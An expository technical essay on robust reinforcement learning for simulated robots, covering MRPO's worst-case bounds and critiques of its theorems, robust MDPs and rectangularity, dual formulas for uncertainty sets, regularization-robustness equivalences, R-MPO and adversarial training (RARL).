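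Suppose a one-centimetre difference in state changes the return by at most 10, the next states in the two environments are 0.01 cm apart on average, and the discount factor is 0.99. The returns in the two environments then differ by at most 9.9. Luo and colleagues call it a strong assumption that the return has such a limit on how fast it changes. The assumption can fail for a robot about to tip over, because a tiny change in its position may decide whether it falls.

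### A lower bound on the worst-case return

MRPO applies the total variation bound to pairs of simulators instead of to a model and reality. Let ξ_w be the environment where the current policy π has its lowest return. For any other environment ξ, let g(ξ) be the gap between the dynamics of ξ and ξ_w, averaged over the states π visits in ξ_w. Let d be the total variation distance between the actions of π and π', averaged over those states. Both averages are computed at each time step, and g(ξ) and d are each the largest value over all time steps.

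Two comparisons give the theorem:

1. Compare π' with π, both in ξ_w. Changing the actions alters the immediate rewards and the later states, and the same kind of sum as before shows that the returns differ by at most 2r_max d/(1−γ)².
2. Compare π in ξ_w with π' in ξ. Now both the actions and the dynamics differ, so the returns differ by at most 2r_max d/(1−γ)² + 2r_max γg(ξ)/(1−γ)².

Adding the two limits and averaging over the environments gives Theorem 1 of Jiang and colleagues:

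J(π',ξ_w) ≥ mean J(π',ξ) − 2r_max γḡ/(1−γ)² − 4r_max d/(1−γ)².

The mean is over the training distribution of ξ, and ḡ is the average of g(ξ) under that distribution. The inequality means that the new policy's return in ξ_w is at least its average return, minus penalties for differences in dynamics and for the change in policy. The derivation does not assume that ξ_w is the worst environment, so the inequality holds for any environment and gives no information about which one will be worst for π'.

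Jiang and colleagues propose to raise the worst-case return by maximising the right-hand side of Theorem 1 over both the policy and the distribution of environments. Exact maximisation would never change the policy. Comparing π in ξ_w with π' in ξ shows that the new policy's return in ξ can exceed J(π,ξ_w) by at most the dynamics penalty plus 2r_max d/(1−γ)². Theorem 1 subtracts the same dynamics penalty and twice that policy term, so its right-hand side is at most J(π,ξ_w) − 2r_max d/(1−γ)², which is highest when d = 0. With γ = 0.99, r_max = 1 and d = 0.001, for example, the policy term could add at most 20 to the return, but Theorem 1 would subtract 40.

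The trust-region bound does not have this problem, because its penalty shrinks with the square of the policy change while the predicted gain shrinks only in proportion to it. Luo and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting how far the policy may move in one iteration and requiring the penalty to be zero for every permitted policy when the model is exact. They can then prove monotonic improvement, because one candidate is the current policy paired with the true dynamics, and its lower bound equals its real return. The candidate with the highest lower bound must therefore have a real return at least as high as the current policy's. The proof assumes that the true dynamics are among the models considered and that the algorithm finds the best candidate exactly.

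MRPO replaces both penalties with constant limits, maximising the average return subject to d ≤ δ₁ and ḡ ≤ δ₂. The policy can now change, but Theorem 1 no longer guarantees that the change will help. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, a limit of δ₁ = 0.01 corresponds to a possible loss of 400, twice the range of returns.

### Choosing which environments to train on

Optimising the policy and the distribution of environments together would take too much computation, so Jiang and colleagues alternate between them. Their theoretical algorithm, Algorithm 1, repeats four steps:

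1. Find ξ_w, the environment with the lowest return under the current policy.
2. Give every environment a score, E(ξ) = J(π,ξ) − 2r_max γg(ξ)/(1−γ)².
3. Keep the environments with E(ξ) ≥ E(ξ_w). The gap between ξ_w and itself is zero, so E(ξ_w) is simply J(π,ξ_w).
4. Make one PPO update on the environments that remain.

The score favours environments where the policy does well or whose dynamics resemble those of ξ_w. Jiang and colleagues wanted the training set to include both poor and good results, so that the policy would not learn only from its worst environment.

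With the theorem's penalty, however, the selection step removes nearly every environment. The penalty is an upper limit on how much the returns in ξ and ξ_w can differ. No environment's return can exceed that of ξ_w by more than this limit, so no score can exceed E(ξ_w). Only ξ_w and any environments with the same score remain. Jiang and colleagues observe that the theoretical penalty would leave a very small training set, and they use a smaller penalty in practice.

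Computing the dynamics gap is also difficult. One way is to put a second simulator into each state of a run, apply the same action and compare the next states, but this is expensive. Jiang and colleagues assume instead that each transition probability changes by at most a constant, L_ξ, times the distance between the parameters:

|P(s'|s,a,ξ) − P(s'|s,a,ξ_w)| ≤ L_ξ ‖ξ − ξ_w‖.

This is called a Lipschitz assumption. It lets the algorithm use the known difference between parameters in place of the difference between dynamics. One adjustable number, κ, combines the theorem's constants and L_ξ, and the score becomes the estimated return minus κ‖ξ − ξ_w‖.

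The assumption fails for a deterministic simulator whose next state depends on ξ. Each transition probability is then 0 or 1, and a probability that jumps from 0 to 1 as ξ changes violates the inequality for every fixed L_ξ. The distance-based bound of Luo and colleagues would support a penalty of the same form if the next state changes smoothly with ξ and the return changes smoothly with the state. But that would not justify the selection rule, because with any valid upper limit on the difference in returns, the rule can select only ξ_w and environments tied with it.

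### A worked example of the practical algorithm

Algorithm 2, the practical version, draws a new set of environments uniformly at each iteration. It runs the policy in each one, treats the environment with the lowest average return as ξ_w, and keeps the environments whose return exceeds that of ξ_w by at least κ times their distance from ξ_w. PPO then updates the policy on the runs from those environments.

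Suppose friction is the only parameter and κ = 1000.

| Friction | Return | Distance from worst | Return − κ × distance | Used for training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1000 | 0 | 1000 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 1200 | 0.1 | 1100 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 1500 | 0.4 | 1100 | Yes |
| 1.1 | 1300 | 0.6 | 700 | No |

Increasing friction from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the return by 200, or 2000 per unit of friction, so κ = 1000 is not a true limit on how fast the return can change. Apart from ties, every environment kept alongside the worst one is evidence that κ is too small to be the penalty in the theorem.

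The algorithm keeps every environment when κ = 0, which makes it domain randomization, and keeps only the worst when κ is very large. Aiming for something in between is reasonable, but a suitable κ has to be found by experiment.

The rule can also discard hard environments. In the example, an environment with a friction of 1.1 would need a return of at least 1600 to stay in the training set. If its return were 1010, almost as bad as the worst, the algorithm would drop it and keep the environment at 0.9, where the policy already does well. A policy that struggles at both ends of a range would therefore train at only one end at a time. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* proposes increasing an environment's weight gradually as the current policy does worse in it, so a second hard environment would still affect training.

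The distance also depends on the units. For the hopper task, Jiang and colleagues varied the robot's density between 750 and 1250 and friction between 0.5 and 1.1. Without rescaling, a density difference of 10 is more than 16 times as large as the whole friction range, even though friction may have more effect on whether the robot slips.

Jiang and colleagues noticed that, with more parameters, the environments in which the policy did badly were often far apart, so a single worst environment did not represent them. In the experiments, they therefore kept an environment in the training set only if it scored at least as high as every one of the worst 10%.

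Taken literally, this makes the rule stricter and can exclude the worst environment. Suppose the worst environment has a friction of 0.5 and a return of 1000, and another environment in the worst 10% has a friction of 0.51 and a return of 1020. With κ = 1000, their scores are 1000 and 1010, so the worst environment no longer qualifies. Jiang and colleagues probably did not intend this, and neither Theorem 1 nor Theorem 2 covers the change.

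The choice of the worst environment is also noisy, because the experiments used only one run per environment. If the robot has a 1% chance of falling at each step in 100 identical environments, there is a 63% chance that it falls on the first step in at least one of them. The algorithm would then treat that environment as the worst. Jiang and colleagues chose one run as a compromise between accuracy and computing time.

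### Does the worst-case return rise at every update?

Theorem 2 states that the worst-case return under Algorithm 1 never falls:

J(π₁,ξ_w¹) ≤ J(π₂,ξ_w²) ≤ … ≤ J(π_N,ξ_w^N),

where ξ_w^k is the worst environment for policy π_k. It assumes that the returns of the worst environments in successive iterations are similar, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the limit on how much the policy can change.

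An update that raises the return in the worst environment can still lower the worst-case return, because a different environment may become the worst. Suppose a policy's returns are 10 in environment A and 11 in environment B. If an update aimed at A changes them to 12 and 8, the worst-case return drops from 10 to 8.

The trust-region bound can guarantee improvement in A, but not in B, if training uses only A, the advantages are exact and the step is small enough. The new worst environment's return is by definition no higher than A's new return, so the proof needs a further assumption to ensure that it has not fallen below A's old return. Assuming only that the two environments are "similar" is too weak. The proof must assume that the new worst return is below A's new return by no more than A has gained, which is nearly the same as assuming the result.

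Smaller steps help only until the returns in A and B are equal. If the returns in the example change in proportion to the size of the step, a fifth of the step brings both to 10.4, which raises the worst case by 0.4. A third of the step gives 10.67 in A and 10 in B, so the worst case is no better than at the start. Once both returns are 10.4, any further step in the same direction lowers the return in B, and so the worst case. The algorithm then needs an update that improves both returns, which training on only one environment may not find.

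Limiting the policy change cannot solve this on its own, because a tighter limit reduces both the gain in A and the loss in B. At realistic step sizes, the limit does not even guarantee that returns stay similar. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, a policy change of d = 0.01 could in theory alter a return by as much as 200, the whole possible range.

In practice, the update may not even improve the environment that was worst before it, because PPO updates the policy to raise the average return over all the environments that remain after selection. In the friction example, suppose an update raises the returns at 0.6 and 0.9 by 100 each but lowers the return at 0.5 by 50. The average over the three rises by 50, while the worst-case return falls from 1000 to 950.

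Theorem 2 also does not bound how far the final policy's worst-case return can fall below the best achievable value. Later work on robust MDPs, including *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), proves convergence to the policy with the highest worst-case return, under its own assumptions.

### Results on six simulated tasks

Jiang and colleagues compared MRPO with domain randomization using PPO and with their own version of EPOpt, which trained only on the worst 10% of runs. They tested the methods on six tasks in Roboschool, an open-source robot simulator, and trained each method with four random seeds. Each iteration used 100 environments, with one run in each.

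Worst-case performance here means the average return over the worst 10% of sampled environments, so the figures below are not the minimum that Theorem 2 refers to. Each figure is an average over 50 iterations after training had levelled off. The highest value for each task and measure is in bold.

| Task | Measure | MRPO | Domain randomization | EPOpt-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | Average | 2064.8 | **2304.7** | 1213.1 |
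| | Worst 10% | **1878.2** | 1704.9 | 1069.3 |
| Hopper | Average | **2257.4** | 2250.0 | 1903.3 |
| | Worst 10% | **2048.0** | 1254.0 | 1440.0 |
| Half-Cheetah | Average | 2537.0 | **2970.0** | 1810.0 |
| | Worst 10% | **2166.7** | 1883.3 | 1278.7 |
| Inverted pendulum | Average | **929.2** | 907.2 | 843.4 |
| | Worst 10% | **350.5** | 239.2 | 332.3 |
| Inverted double pendulum | Average | 9185.2 | 8252.6 | **9222.2** |
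| | Worst 10% | 5137.0 | 1354.5 | **5450.4** |
| Cartpole | Average | **998.7** | 995.5 | 895.4 |
| | Worst 10% | **988.4** | 961.6 | 791.4 |

MRPO had a higher worst-10% return than domain randomization on all six tasks. The difference was largest on the double pendulum, where MRPO's return was almost four times as high, and on Hopper, where it was 63% higher. MRPO's average return on Hopper was no lower than domain randomization's.

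The protection lowered MRPO's average on two tasks, by 10% on Walker2d and 15% on Half-Cheetah compared with domain randomization. Jiang and colleagues write that MRPO does not significantly reduce the average on any task, which is hard to reconcile with the Half-Cheetah result. On that task, MRPO lost 433 points on average and gained 283 in the worst tenth of environments, and whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the use.

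Several of the smaller differences may be due to chance. On the double pendulum, the worst-10% returns of MRPO and the EPOpt-style method differed by 313 points, but the reported errors were about 1400 for MRPO and 1700 for the EPOpt-style method. On Walker2d, MRPO's worst-10% return was 173 points higher than domain randomization's, but the error on the domain randomization figure was 235. The gains on Hopper and Half-Cheetah are clearer.

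Surprisingly, EPOpt-style training on the worst runs gave a lower worst-10% return than ordinary domain randomization on Walker2d, Half-Cheetah and cartpole. Rajeswaran and colleagues had found the opposite on their own hopper, but they used 240 runs per iteration and trained on all of them for the first 100 iterations. Each EPOpt-style update here used only ten runs. If the comparison also skipped the initial phase of training on all runs, it would understate what EPOpt can do.

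The experiments do not show whether the worst case improved at every update. Jiang and colleagues plot the worst-10% return during training, but they average the curves over four seeds, which can hide a drop in a single run. The algorithm also draws 100 new environments at each iteration, so a curve can change because the sample became easier or harder.

They tested fixed κ values of 5, 20, 40 and 60 on Hopper. κ = 5 gave the highest average return and κ = 60 the highest worst-10% return, as one would expect if a larger κ leaves more of the training to the worst environments. Raising κ gradually to a high value did best on both measures. This schedule resembles EPOpt's switch from training on all runs to training on the worst ones.

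### Parameters outside the training range

Jiang and colleagues also tested the policies on parameter values not used in training. They trained the Walker2d policies with friction between 0.2 and 2.5 and density between 750 and 1250, then tested them with friction between 0.05 and 0.2 and density between 1 and 750. For the inverted pendulum tests, they made the cart smaller and the pole shorter than in any training environment.

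Performance fell for all three methods as friction or cart size decreased. Density and pole length had less obvious effects. MRPO kept high returns over a wider range of test settings than the other methods, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that both average and worst-case performance in training matter for performance elsewhere. Their heatmaps show results for the best policy each method produced in training. Each result is an average over five runs, but testing only the best policy does not show how much the outcome varies between training runs.

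Low friction makes a walking robot more likely to slip, so the hardest training environments were probably near the low end of the friction range, where the test range also began. Extra practice there would prepare a policy for still lower friction, but it might do less for an unseen difficulty at the other end of the range, such as a much heavier robot.

To apply Theorem 1 to an environment outside the training range, one must know how far its dynamics are from those of the training environments. One can calculate this distance in a simulator but would have to measure it on a real machine. Jiang and colleagues mention bending bodies and fluid dynamics as effects that simulators model poorly, but their tests changed only parameters they had also varied in training.

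## How is the worst transition computed, and when is that tractable?

MRPO looks for the worst environment by running the policy in a sample of simulators. A robust MDP instead builds the worst case into the value of each action. Iyengar (2005), in *Robust Dynamic Programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, set out the approach for problems with finitely many states and actions. The engineer specifies an uncertainty set 𝒫 of possible transition dynamics, and the aim is to find the policy that solves

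max_π min_{P∈𝒫} E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

It helps to imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then picks the P in 𝒫 that hurts it most.

*First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (Li, Lan and Zhao, 2022) gives an example where a small change in the transition probabilities changes the best decision. An agent can go right and collect a reward of 1 at once, or go left along a chain of states towards a later reward whose discounted value is 1.01. Left is slightly better if every step works, as the nominal model assumes. But if each of 99 steps has a 1% chance of ending in a dead end, going left is worth only 1.01 × 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.37. Going right therefore gives up 0.01 if the nominal model is correct and gains 0.63 if the steps can fail.

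### The robust Bellman equation

In an ordinary MDP, the value of a state under the best policy satisfies the Bellman equation, which combines the immediate reward with the expected value of the next state. The robust version adds a minimum:

V(s) = max_a [ r(s,a) + γ min_{p∈𝒫(s,a)} Σ p(s') V(s') ].

Here 𝒫(s,a) is the set of next-state distributions that the opponent may choose after action a in state s. A backup is one computation of the expression in square brackets.

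Suppose an action earns no immediate reward and leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 with probability 0.1. The expected next value is 9, so with γ = 0.9 the ordinary backup gives 8.1. If the opponent can choose any distribution within a total variation distance of 0.1 of this one, the worst choice moves a probability of 0.1 from the good state to the bad one. This lowers the expected next value to 8 and the backup to 7.2.

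Value iteration repeats these backups for every state, and it converges for the same reason as in an ordinary MDP. If two sets of value estimates differ by at most x in any state, their expected next values under any single distribution also differ by at most x. Taking the minimum over distributions can't widen this gap, because the distribution that is worst for one set of estimates gives at most x more under the other. Taking the best action can't widen it either, and the discount then reduces it to at most γx. The backup is therefore a contraction, which means that it leaves exactly one set of values unchanged and that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, an error of 100 falls below 1 within 44 rounds.

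However, the solution may not be the worst-case return over the engineer's uncertainty set. Grand-Clément (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that one can apply the robust backup to any uncertainty set, but there may be no single P in the set that attains the minimum in every state at once. The backup then combines transition probabilities from different environments in the set into an environment outside it.

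### Rectangularity and the hardness of the general problem

Rectangularity rules this problem out by letting the opponent combine the pieces freely. There are two common versions:

- **By state and action.** The opponent chooses a next-state distribution for each state and action independently of all the others.
- **By state.** The choices in different states are independent, but the choices for different actions in the same state may depend on each other.

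Every set that is rectangular by state and action is also rectangular by state. According to *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024), the two 2005 papers proved that dynamic programming methods, such as value iteration, work for sets that are rectangular by state and action. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) extended the proof to sets that are rectangular by state.

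For a fixed policy, the opponent's task is an ordinary MDP. In each state, the opponent picks a transition distribution, as an agent would pick an action, to minimise the agent's return. Value iteration can therefore find the worst dynamics for a policy just as it finds the best policy for known dynamics.

The two versions can favour different policies. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, an agent chooses between two buttons. One leads to a state with a reward of 1 and the other to a state with no reward, after which the agent returns to the buttons. The agent doesn't know which button is which. If the set is rectangular by state and action, the opponent can make both buttons lead to no reward, so every policy is worth 0. If the set is rectangular only by state, the opponent has to let one button lead to the reward. The best memoryless policy then presses each button half the time,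 because the opponent would remove the reward from any button it pressed more often. With γ = 0.9, this policy earns 2.37, half of the 4.74 it would earn by always pressing the rewarding button. By contrast, when a set is rectangular by state and action, some deterministic policy is always optimal.

A policy with memory can do better if the wiring is fixed. It earns 4.29 by pressing a random button once, seeing the result, and then always pressing the good button. This advantage disappears if the set also includes every mixture of the two wirings, because the opponent can then choose a mixture in which each button leads to the good state half the time, so there is nothing to learn. The theorem that a memoryless policy is optimal under rectangularity by state assumes that the set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members.

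Without rectangularity, even evaluating a fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément gives a proof, adapted from Goh and colleagues, that uses a map of towns and one-way roads. The agent has no choices and earns a reward of 1 each time it is in its home town. The opponent sets the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities on the roads into each town must add up to 1, and so must those on the roads out. To minimise the return, the opponent keeps the agent away from home for as long as possible. With n towns, the return can fall to 1/(1 − γⁿ) only if some round trip visits every town exactly once. Deciding whether such a trip exists is NP-hard, so computing the worst-case return is at least as hard.

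The rule about incoming probabilities makes the problem hard because it links the opponent's choices in different towns. Wiesemann and colleagues proved that finding the best robust policy for a general uncertainty set is also NP-hard.

### One friction for the whole floor

Many physical uncertainties are linked across states in this way. Suppose a robot has to slide a box across a floor and then stop it on a mark. The friction is either low or high, but it is the same everywhere. Low friction makes sliding easier and stopping harder.

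| Friction | Slides the box | Stops it on the mark | Completes the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| High | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| High, then low | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The real worst case is a 45% chance of success. A rectangular set also includes the last row, because the opponent can choose the friction separately in each state, so the calculated worst case is 25%.

The 25% figure is still a valid lower bound, since the rectangular set contains both real possibilities, but it can lead to the wrong decision. If the robot could instead carry the box, with a 30% chance of success on any floor, the rectangular calculation would favour carrying, even though sliding is better at either level of friction. But if the floor might have wet patches, the case in the last row could really happen.

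Some uncertainty sets keep part of the link between states and are still tractable. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, propose factor-based sets, in which a small number of uncertain factors determine all the transition probabilities:

P(s'|s,a) = Σ_i u_i(s,a) w_i(s').

Each factor w_i is a distribution over next states, and the known weights u_i(s,a) specify how much it contributes for each state and action. If the opponent chooses each factor from a separate set, the worst case can be computed efficiently. A change to one factor affects every state that uses it. The model is less suited to robots, which usually move only to nearby states. A few distributions shared by all states cannot describe such movement, so the number of factors may have to grow with the number of states.

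Mannor, Mebel and Xu introduced k-rectangular sets in 2016, in which the opponent's earlier choices can leave at most k different sets of remaining choices. For example, if the opponent may disturb at most three states, only the number of disturbances left matters for the future, so the algorithm can add that number to the state and use dynamic programming again. A friction coefficient that could take any value in a range would leave infinitely many sets of remaining choices, so one would have to approximate it with a few values.

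*Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) also describes the dynamics with weights shared by all states, and gives friction and wind as examples. Its features depend on the current state, so the model can represent local movement. But the method is designed to perform well across many environments rather than in the worst one, and its policy needs the new environment's weights as an input, so it adapts to a known change.

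### Turning the inner minimum into a search for one number

Even with a rectangular set, each backup requires minimising over probability distributions, each of which has a thousand entries if there are a thousand possible next states. For common uncertainty sets, duality makes it possible to get the same answer by maximising over a single number.

For a total variation radius δ around a nominal distribution p₀, the worst expected value is

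max_c { E_{p₀}[min(V(s'), c)] − δ(c − V_min) },

where V_min is the lowest value of any state and c is a cap between V_min and the highest value. Suppose three next states are worth 10, 6 and 0, with nominal probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and let δ = 0.6. The opponent removes probability from the best states first, taking 0.5 from the state worth 10 and 0.1 from the one worth 6, and moves it all to the state worth 0. This leaves 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. In the formula, caps of 10, 6 and 0 give 1.4, 1.8 and 0, so the maximum is also 1.8. Only the values of the states have to be tried as caps, because the expression is a straight line between them.

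The other common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(s') ln[p(s')/p₀(s')]. For a KL radius δ, the worst expected value is

max_{λ>0} { −λ ln E_{p₀}[exp(−V(s')/λ)] − λδ }.

The opponent multiplies each nominal probability by exp(−V(s')/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the first worked backup, with next states worth 10 and 0, a KL radius of 0.0444 again changes the probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, so the expected next value is 8. The maximum is at λ ≈ 12.3.

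Both formulas take expectations only under the nominal model, so a learner can estimate them from experience in the source environment, although the total variation formula also needs V_min. SCPO uses Wasserstein sets, which have a different dual that involves searching nearby states.

The two measures can rank actions differently. Suppose action A is the one from the worked backup, and action B leads with certainty to a state worth 8.5. Neither action gives an immediate reward, γ is 0.9, and no state is worth less than 0.

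| Uncertainty set | Backup for A | Backup for B | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model only | 8.10 | 7.65 | A |
| Total variation radius 0.1 | 7.20 | 6.89 | A |
| KL radius 0.0444 | 7.20 | 7.65 | B |

The total variation set allows the opponent to send the agent to the worst state after either action, even though this has zero probability after B under the nominal model. The KL set leaves B unchanged, because the divergence is infinite if p gives any probability to a next state that p₀ rules out.

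A KL set therefore does not protect against transitions missing from the nominal model. For example, if a model is learned from data that contain no slipping, no KL set around that model includes slipping. If the nominal model is a deterministic simulator, the KL set contains only the simulator itself, however large the radius.

Total variation has a different problem in a deterministic simulator, where the worst expected next value is always (1 − δ)V(s') + δV_min. If the radius δ is the same everywhere and episodes never end, the last term adds the same constant to every action. The robust policy is then the policy that would be best in the simulator with a discount factor of γ(1 − δ). With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, the discount factor becomes 0.891 and the effective horizon shrinks from 100 steps to about nine. This doesn't prepare the policy for changes in friction or mass unless the engineer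 includes their plausible effects in the uncertainty set.

### When a penalty has the same effect as a worst case

In the first worked backup, the opponent lowered the expected next value by 0.1 × (10 − 0). An algorithm could subtract that amount directly and skip the search for the worst distribution. Several papers show that familiar penalties, or regularisers, are equivalent to worst cases, each over a specific set of disturbances.

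*Twice Regularized MDPs and the Equivalence Between Robustness and Regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) starts with uncertain rewards. Suppose the opponent can change each state's list of action rewards by a vector of length at most α. The worst change lowers the policy's expected reward in that state by α‖π_s‖, where ‖π_s‖ is the length of the vector of action probabilities. With two actions, a deterministic policy loses α and an even split loses about 0.71α. Optimising against the worst change therefore favours more random policies, as an entropy bonus does.

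If the opponent can also change the table of transition probabilities in each state by a total length of at most β, the penalty becomes

(α + γβ‖V‖) ‖π_s‖.

The regularizer depends on both the policy and the values, which is why the method is called "twice regularized". The equivalence between robustness and regularization is exact for these uncertainty sets, which are rectangular by state, and it means a robust backup takes about as much computation as an ordinary one.

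The sets do not require the changed transition probabilities to add up to 1, so the penalty covers many impossible changes as well as every real change of the given size. For example, if every state is worth 50, no real change in the dynamics can affect the return, but the transition penalty is still positive, and with 100 states ‖V‖ is 500. The impossible changes also weaken the convergence proof, which requires β to be below (1 − γ)/(γ√n) for n states, among other conditions. With γ = 0.99 and 100 states, this limit is about 0.001. The ordinary robust backup does not have this restriction because it is a contraction for any set of valid distributions.

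Eysenbach and Levine (2022), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, study algorithms such as SAC that add an entropy bonus to the reward. They prove an exact equivalence for certain changes in the reward. In a one-step problem with two actions, for example, let the opponent lower the two rewards by u₁ and u₂, where negative numbers are increases, subject to

e^{u₁} + e^{u₂} ≤ 2.

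A policy that always takes the first action can lose almost ln 2, or 0.69, but only if the opponent makes the other action's reward very large. A policy that chooses both actions with equal probability cannot lose anything. In general, the worst loss is ln 2 minus the policy's entropy, so adding the entropy to the reward gives the worst-case return plus a constant. Over many steps, the limit on the opponent applies on average over the states the policy visits, so the set of allowed disturbances depends on the policy.

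For changed dynamics, Eysenbach and Levine prove only a lower bound. It applies to tasks with positive rewards and a fixed number of steps, and it requires replacing the task reward in training with its logarithm divided by the number of steps, plus the entropy of the next state. Ordinary SAC does not meet this condition because it trains on the task reward itself.

The dynamics bound covers changes for which

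ln ∬ p(s'|s,a') / p̃(s'|s,a') da' ds',

summed along the policy's runs in the source environment, is on average at most some ε. Here p is the source dynamics and p̃ the changed dynamics. The ratio is large wherever a next state becomes much less likely than before, so the opponent cannot make the usual outcomes nearly impossible. The theorem establishes that some positive ε exists, but the engineer does not get to choose it. For a deterministic simulator with continuous states, the entropy of the next state is minus infinity, and the bound guarantees only that the return is not negative. Most of the robot simulations used to test these algorithms are deterministic or close to it.

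### Taking the minimum inside a deep learning algorithm

Mankowitz and colleagues apply the robust backup to robot control with neural networks. Their method, R-MPO, is a version of maximum a posteriori policy optimization (MPO), an actor-critic algorithm. The uncertainty set is a list of three simulators that differ in one quantity, such as the length of a pole. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the policy in the nominal simulator and store the states, actions and rewards.
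2. For each stored state and action, find the next state in each of the three simulators.
3. Use the critic to value the three next states, and train it towards the reward plus γ times the lowest of these values.
4. Sample several actions in each state, give those with higher critic values exponentially greater weight, and fit the policy to the weighted actions.

Steps 2 and 3 replace the way ordinary MPO trains its critic, and other algorithms with a critic can use the same change. A "soft-robust" variant replaces the lowest value with the average. Most experiments use versions that add an entropy term.

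The algorithm takes a separate minimum for each transition, so it in effect trains against a pole whose length can change at every step. The pole in the tests keeps one length throughout, so this training is pessimistic in the same way as in the friction example. Sampling can add to the pessimism. Suppose the three simulators are identical but the algorithm samples a separate next action in each, and each action is equally likely to have a value of 9 or 11. The average value is 10, but the lowest of three samples averages 9.25.

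The tests used nine simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with five training runs per method and 30,000 episodes per run. Mankowitz and colleagues then tested each trained policy on three settings of the same quantity that were not used in its training. In the first version of the paper, for example, they trained a walking robot with thighs 0.225 to 0.25 metres long and tested it with thighs 0.35 to 0.4 metres long. The cartpole tests were easier because some of the test lengths lay between the training lengths.

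The robust version beat the non-robust one on all nine tasks. On one walking task, it learned to drag a leg instead of walking normally. The soft-robust version beat the non-robust one on every task except the cheetah, but did not beat the fully robust version. On two tasks with a wider range of tests, the soft-robust version was better near the nominal setting but fell behind as the changes grew.

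Mankowitz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot hand to turn a cube to a requested orientation. This is a much larger problem, with 79 numbers describing the state and 20 controlling the hand. The uncertainty set contained three cube sizes. Over five runs of 6,000 episodes each, the robust policy outperformed the non-robust one on unseen cube sizes, especially smaller ones.

The robust critic is trained on three next states for every one used by the ordinary critic, so the extra data might explain the improvement. Mankowitz and colleagues tested this on cartpole and pendulum by training the non-robust version for three times as many episodes. The extra training did not improve performance and sometimes made it worse. Domain randomization with the same three simulators also did worse than the robust version. On the pendulum, domain randomization improved with 100 simulators but still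 did not beat the robust version trained on three.

However, the choice of nominal simulator favoured the robust method. In the main tests, the simulator used the smallest parameter value in the uncertainty set, while most tests used much larger values. Moving the nominal setting closer to the test settings improved the non-robust policy, which then performed about as well as the robust one on cartpole. On the pendulum, the middle nominal setting was still far from the test settings, and the robust policy kept a clear lead.

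The robust policy's performance also depended on which lengths the set contained. On the pendulum, tested at lengths of 1.5 to 1.7 metres, the policy improved as the longest of the three training lengths came closer to the test range. On cartpole, where the longest test pole was 2.3 metres, raising the longest training pole to 3.5 metres made the robust policy worse, although it still beat the non-robust one. All these tests changed a quantity that the training set had also varied, so they do not show how the policy would cope with a bending pole or a worn joint.

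Mankowitz and colleagues prove that the exact robust backup with an entropy term is a contraction, but a neural network only approximates that backup. If each round of value iteration adds an error of up to ε, their bound guarantees only that the final policy is within 2γε/(1 − γ)² of the best robust value, even after unlimited rounds. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this is 198. The highest possible return is 100 when rewards are between 0 and 1, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for the trained policy.

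The method also needs several simulators to compare. A factory may instead have records from several robots that do the same job but differ slightly in wear and calibration. To imitate this, Mankowitz and colleagues generated data from cartpoles with different pole lengths and pendulums with different masses, trained one transition model on each dataset, and used these models as the uncertainty set. With as few as 100 data points per model, the models were too inaccurate and the policies did badly. With more data, the policies outperformed those trained with the true simulators, especially under large changes, but this advantage disappeared with the largest datasets, of up to a million points. Mankowitz and colleagues suggest that slightly wrong models helped because their small errors around each correct next state made the opponent stronger.

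## Can an opponent trained alongside the policy find the worst dynamics?

The methods described so far need somebody to list the simulators or parameters that may vary. Adversarial training replaces the list with a second policy, which learns to disturb the robot while the first policy learns the task. The second policy finds damaging disturbances, and policies trained against it often cope better with changed mass and friction. But when both policies are neural networks, nobody has proved that the second one finds the worst disturbance, and training can fail even in a system with a single state variable.

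### A second network that pushes the robot

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) treat an error in the model as an unexpected force. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the effect resembles extra forces at the feet that oppose the motion. Their method, RARL, trains a protagonist that controls the robot's motors and an adversary that applies forces to chosen points on the robot's body. Both observe the state and act at the same time. The protagonist receives reward r and the adversary receives −r, so the game is zero-sum.

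Training alternates between two phases:

1. Hold the adversary fixed, run both policies together, and update the protagonist with TRPO to raise the return.
2. Hold the protagonist fixed, run both again, and update the adversary with TRPO to lower the return.

The engineer decides where the forces act and how strong they can be. The adversary pushed the hopper's foot, and the half-cheetah's torso and both feet. Pinto and colleagues treat the force limit as a counterpart to the fraction of worst runs in EPOpt, since stronger forces produce worse runs, but they do not prove that a given limit corresponds to a particular fraction.

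The forces the adversary learned make physical sense. When the cart was still and the pole was leaning, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up to stay underneath.

Practising against an adversary did not lower performance in the standard simulator with no adversary. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each of five tasks. The best RARL policy scored 5444 on the half-cheetah, compared with 5093 for ordinary TRPO, and 5854 on a two-legged walker, compared with 5418. On the other three tasks, the two methods were within about 1% of each other.

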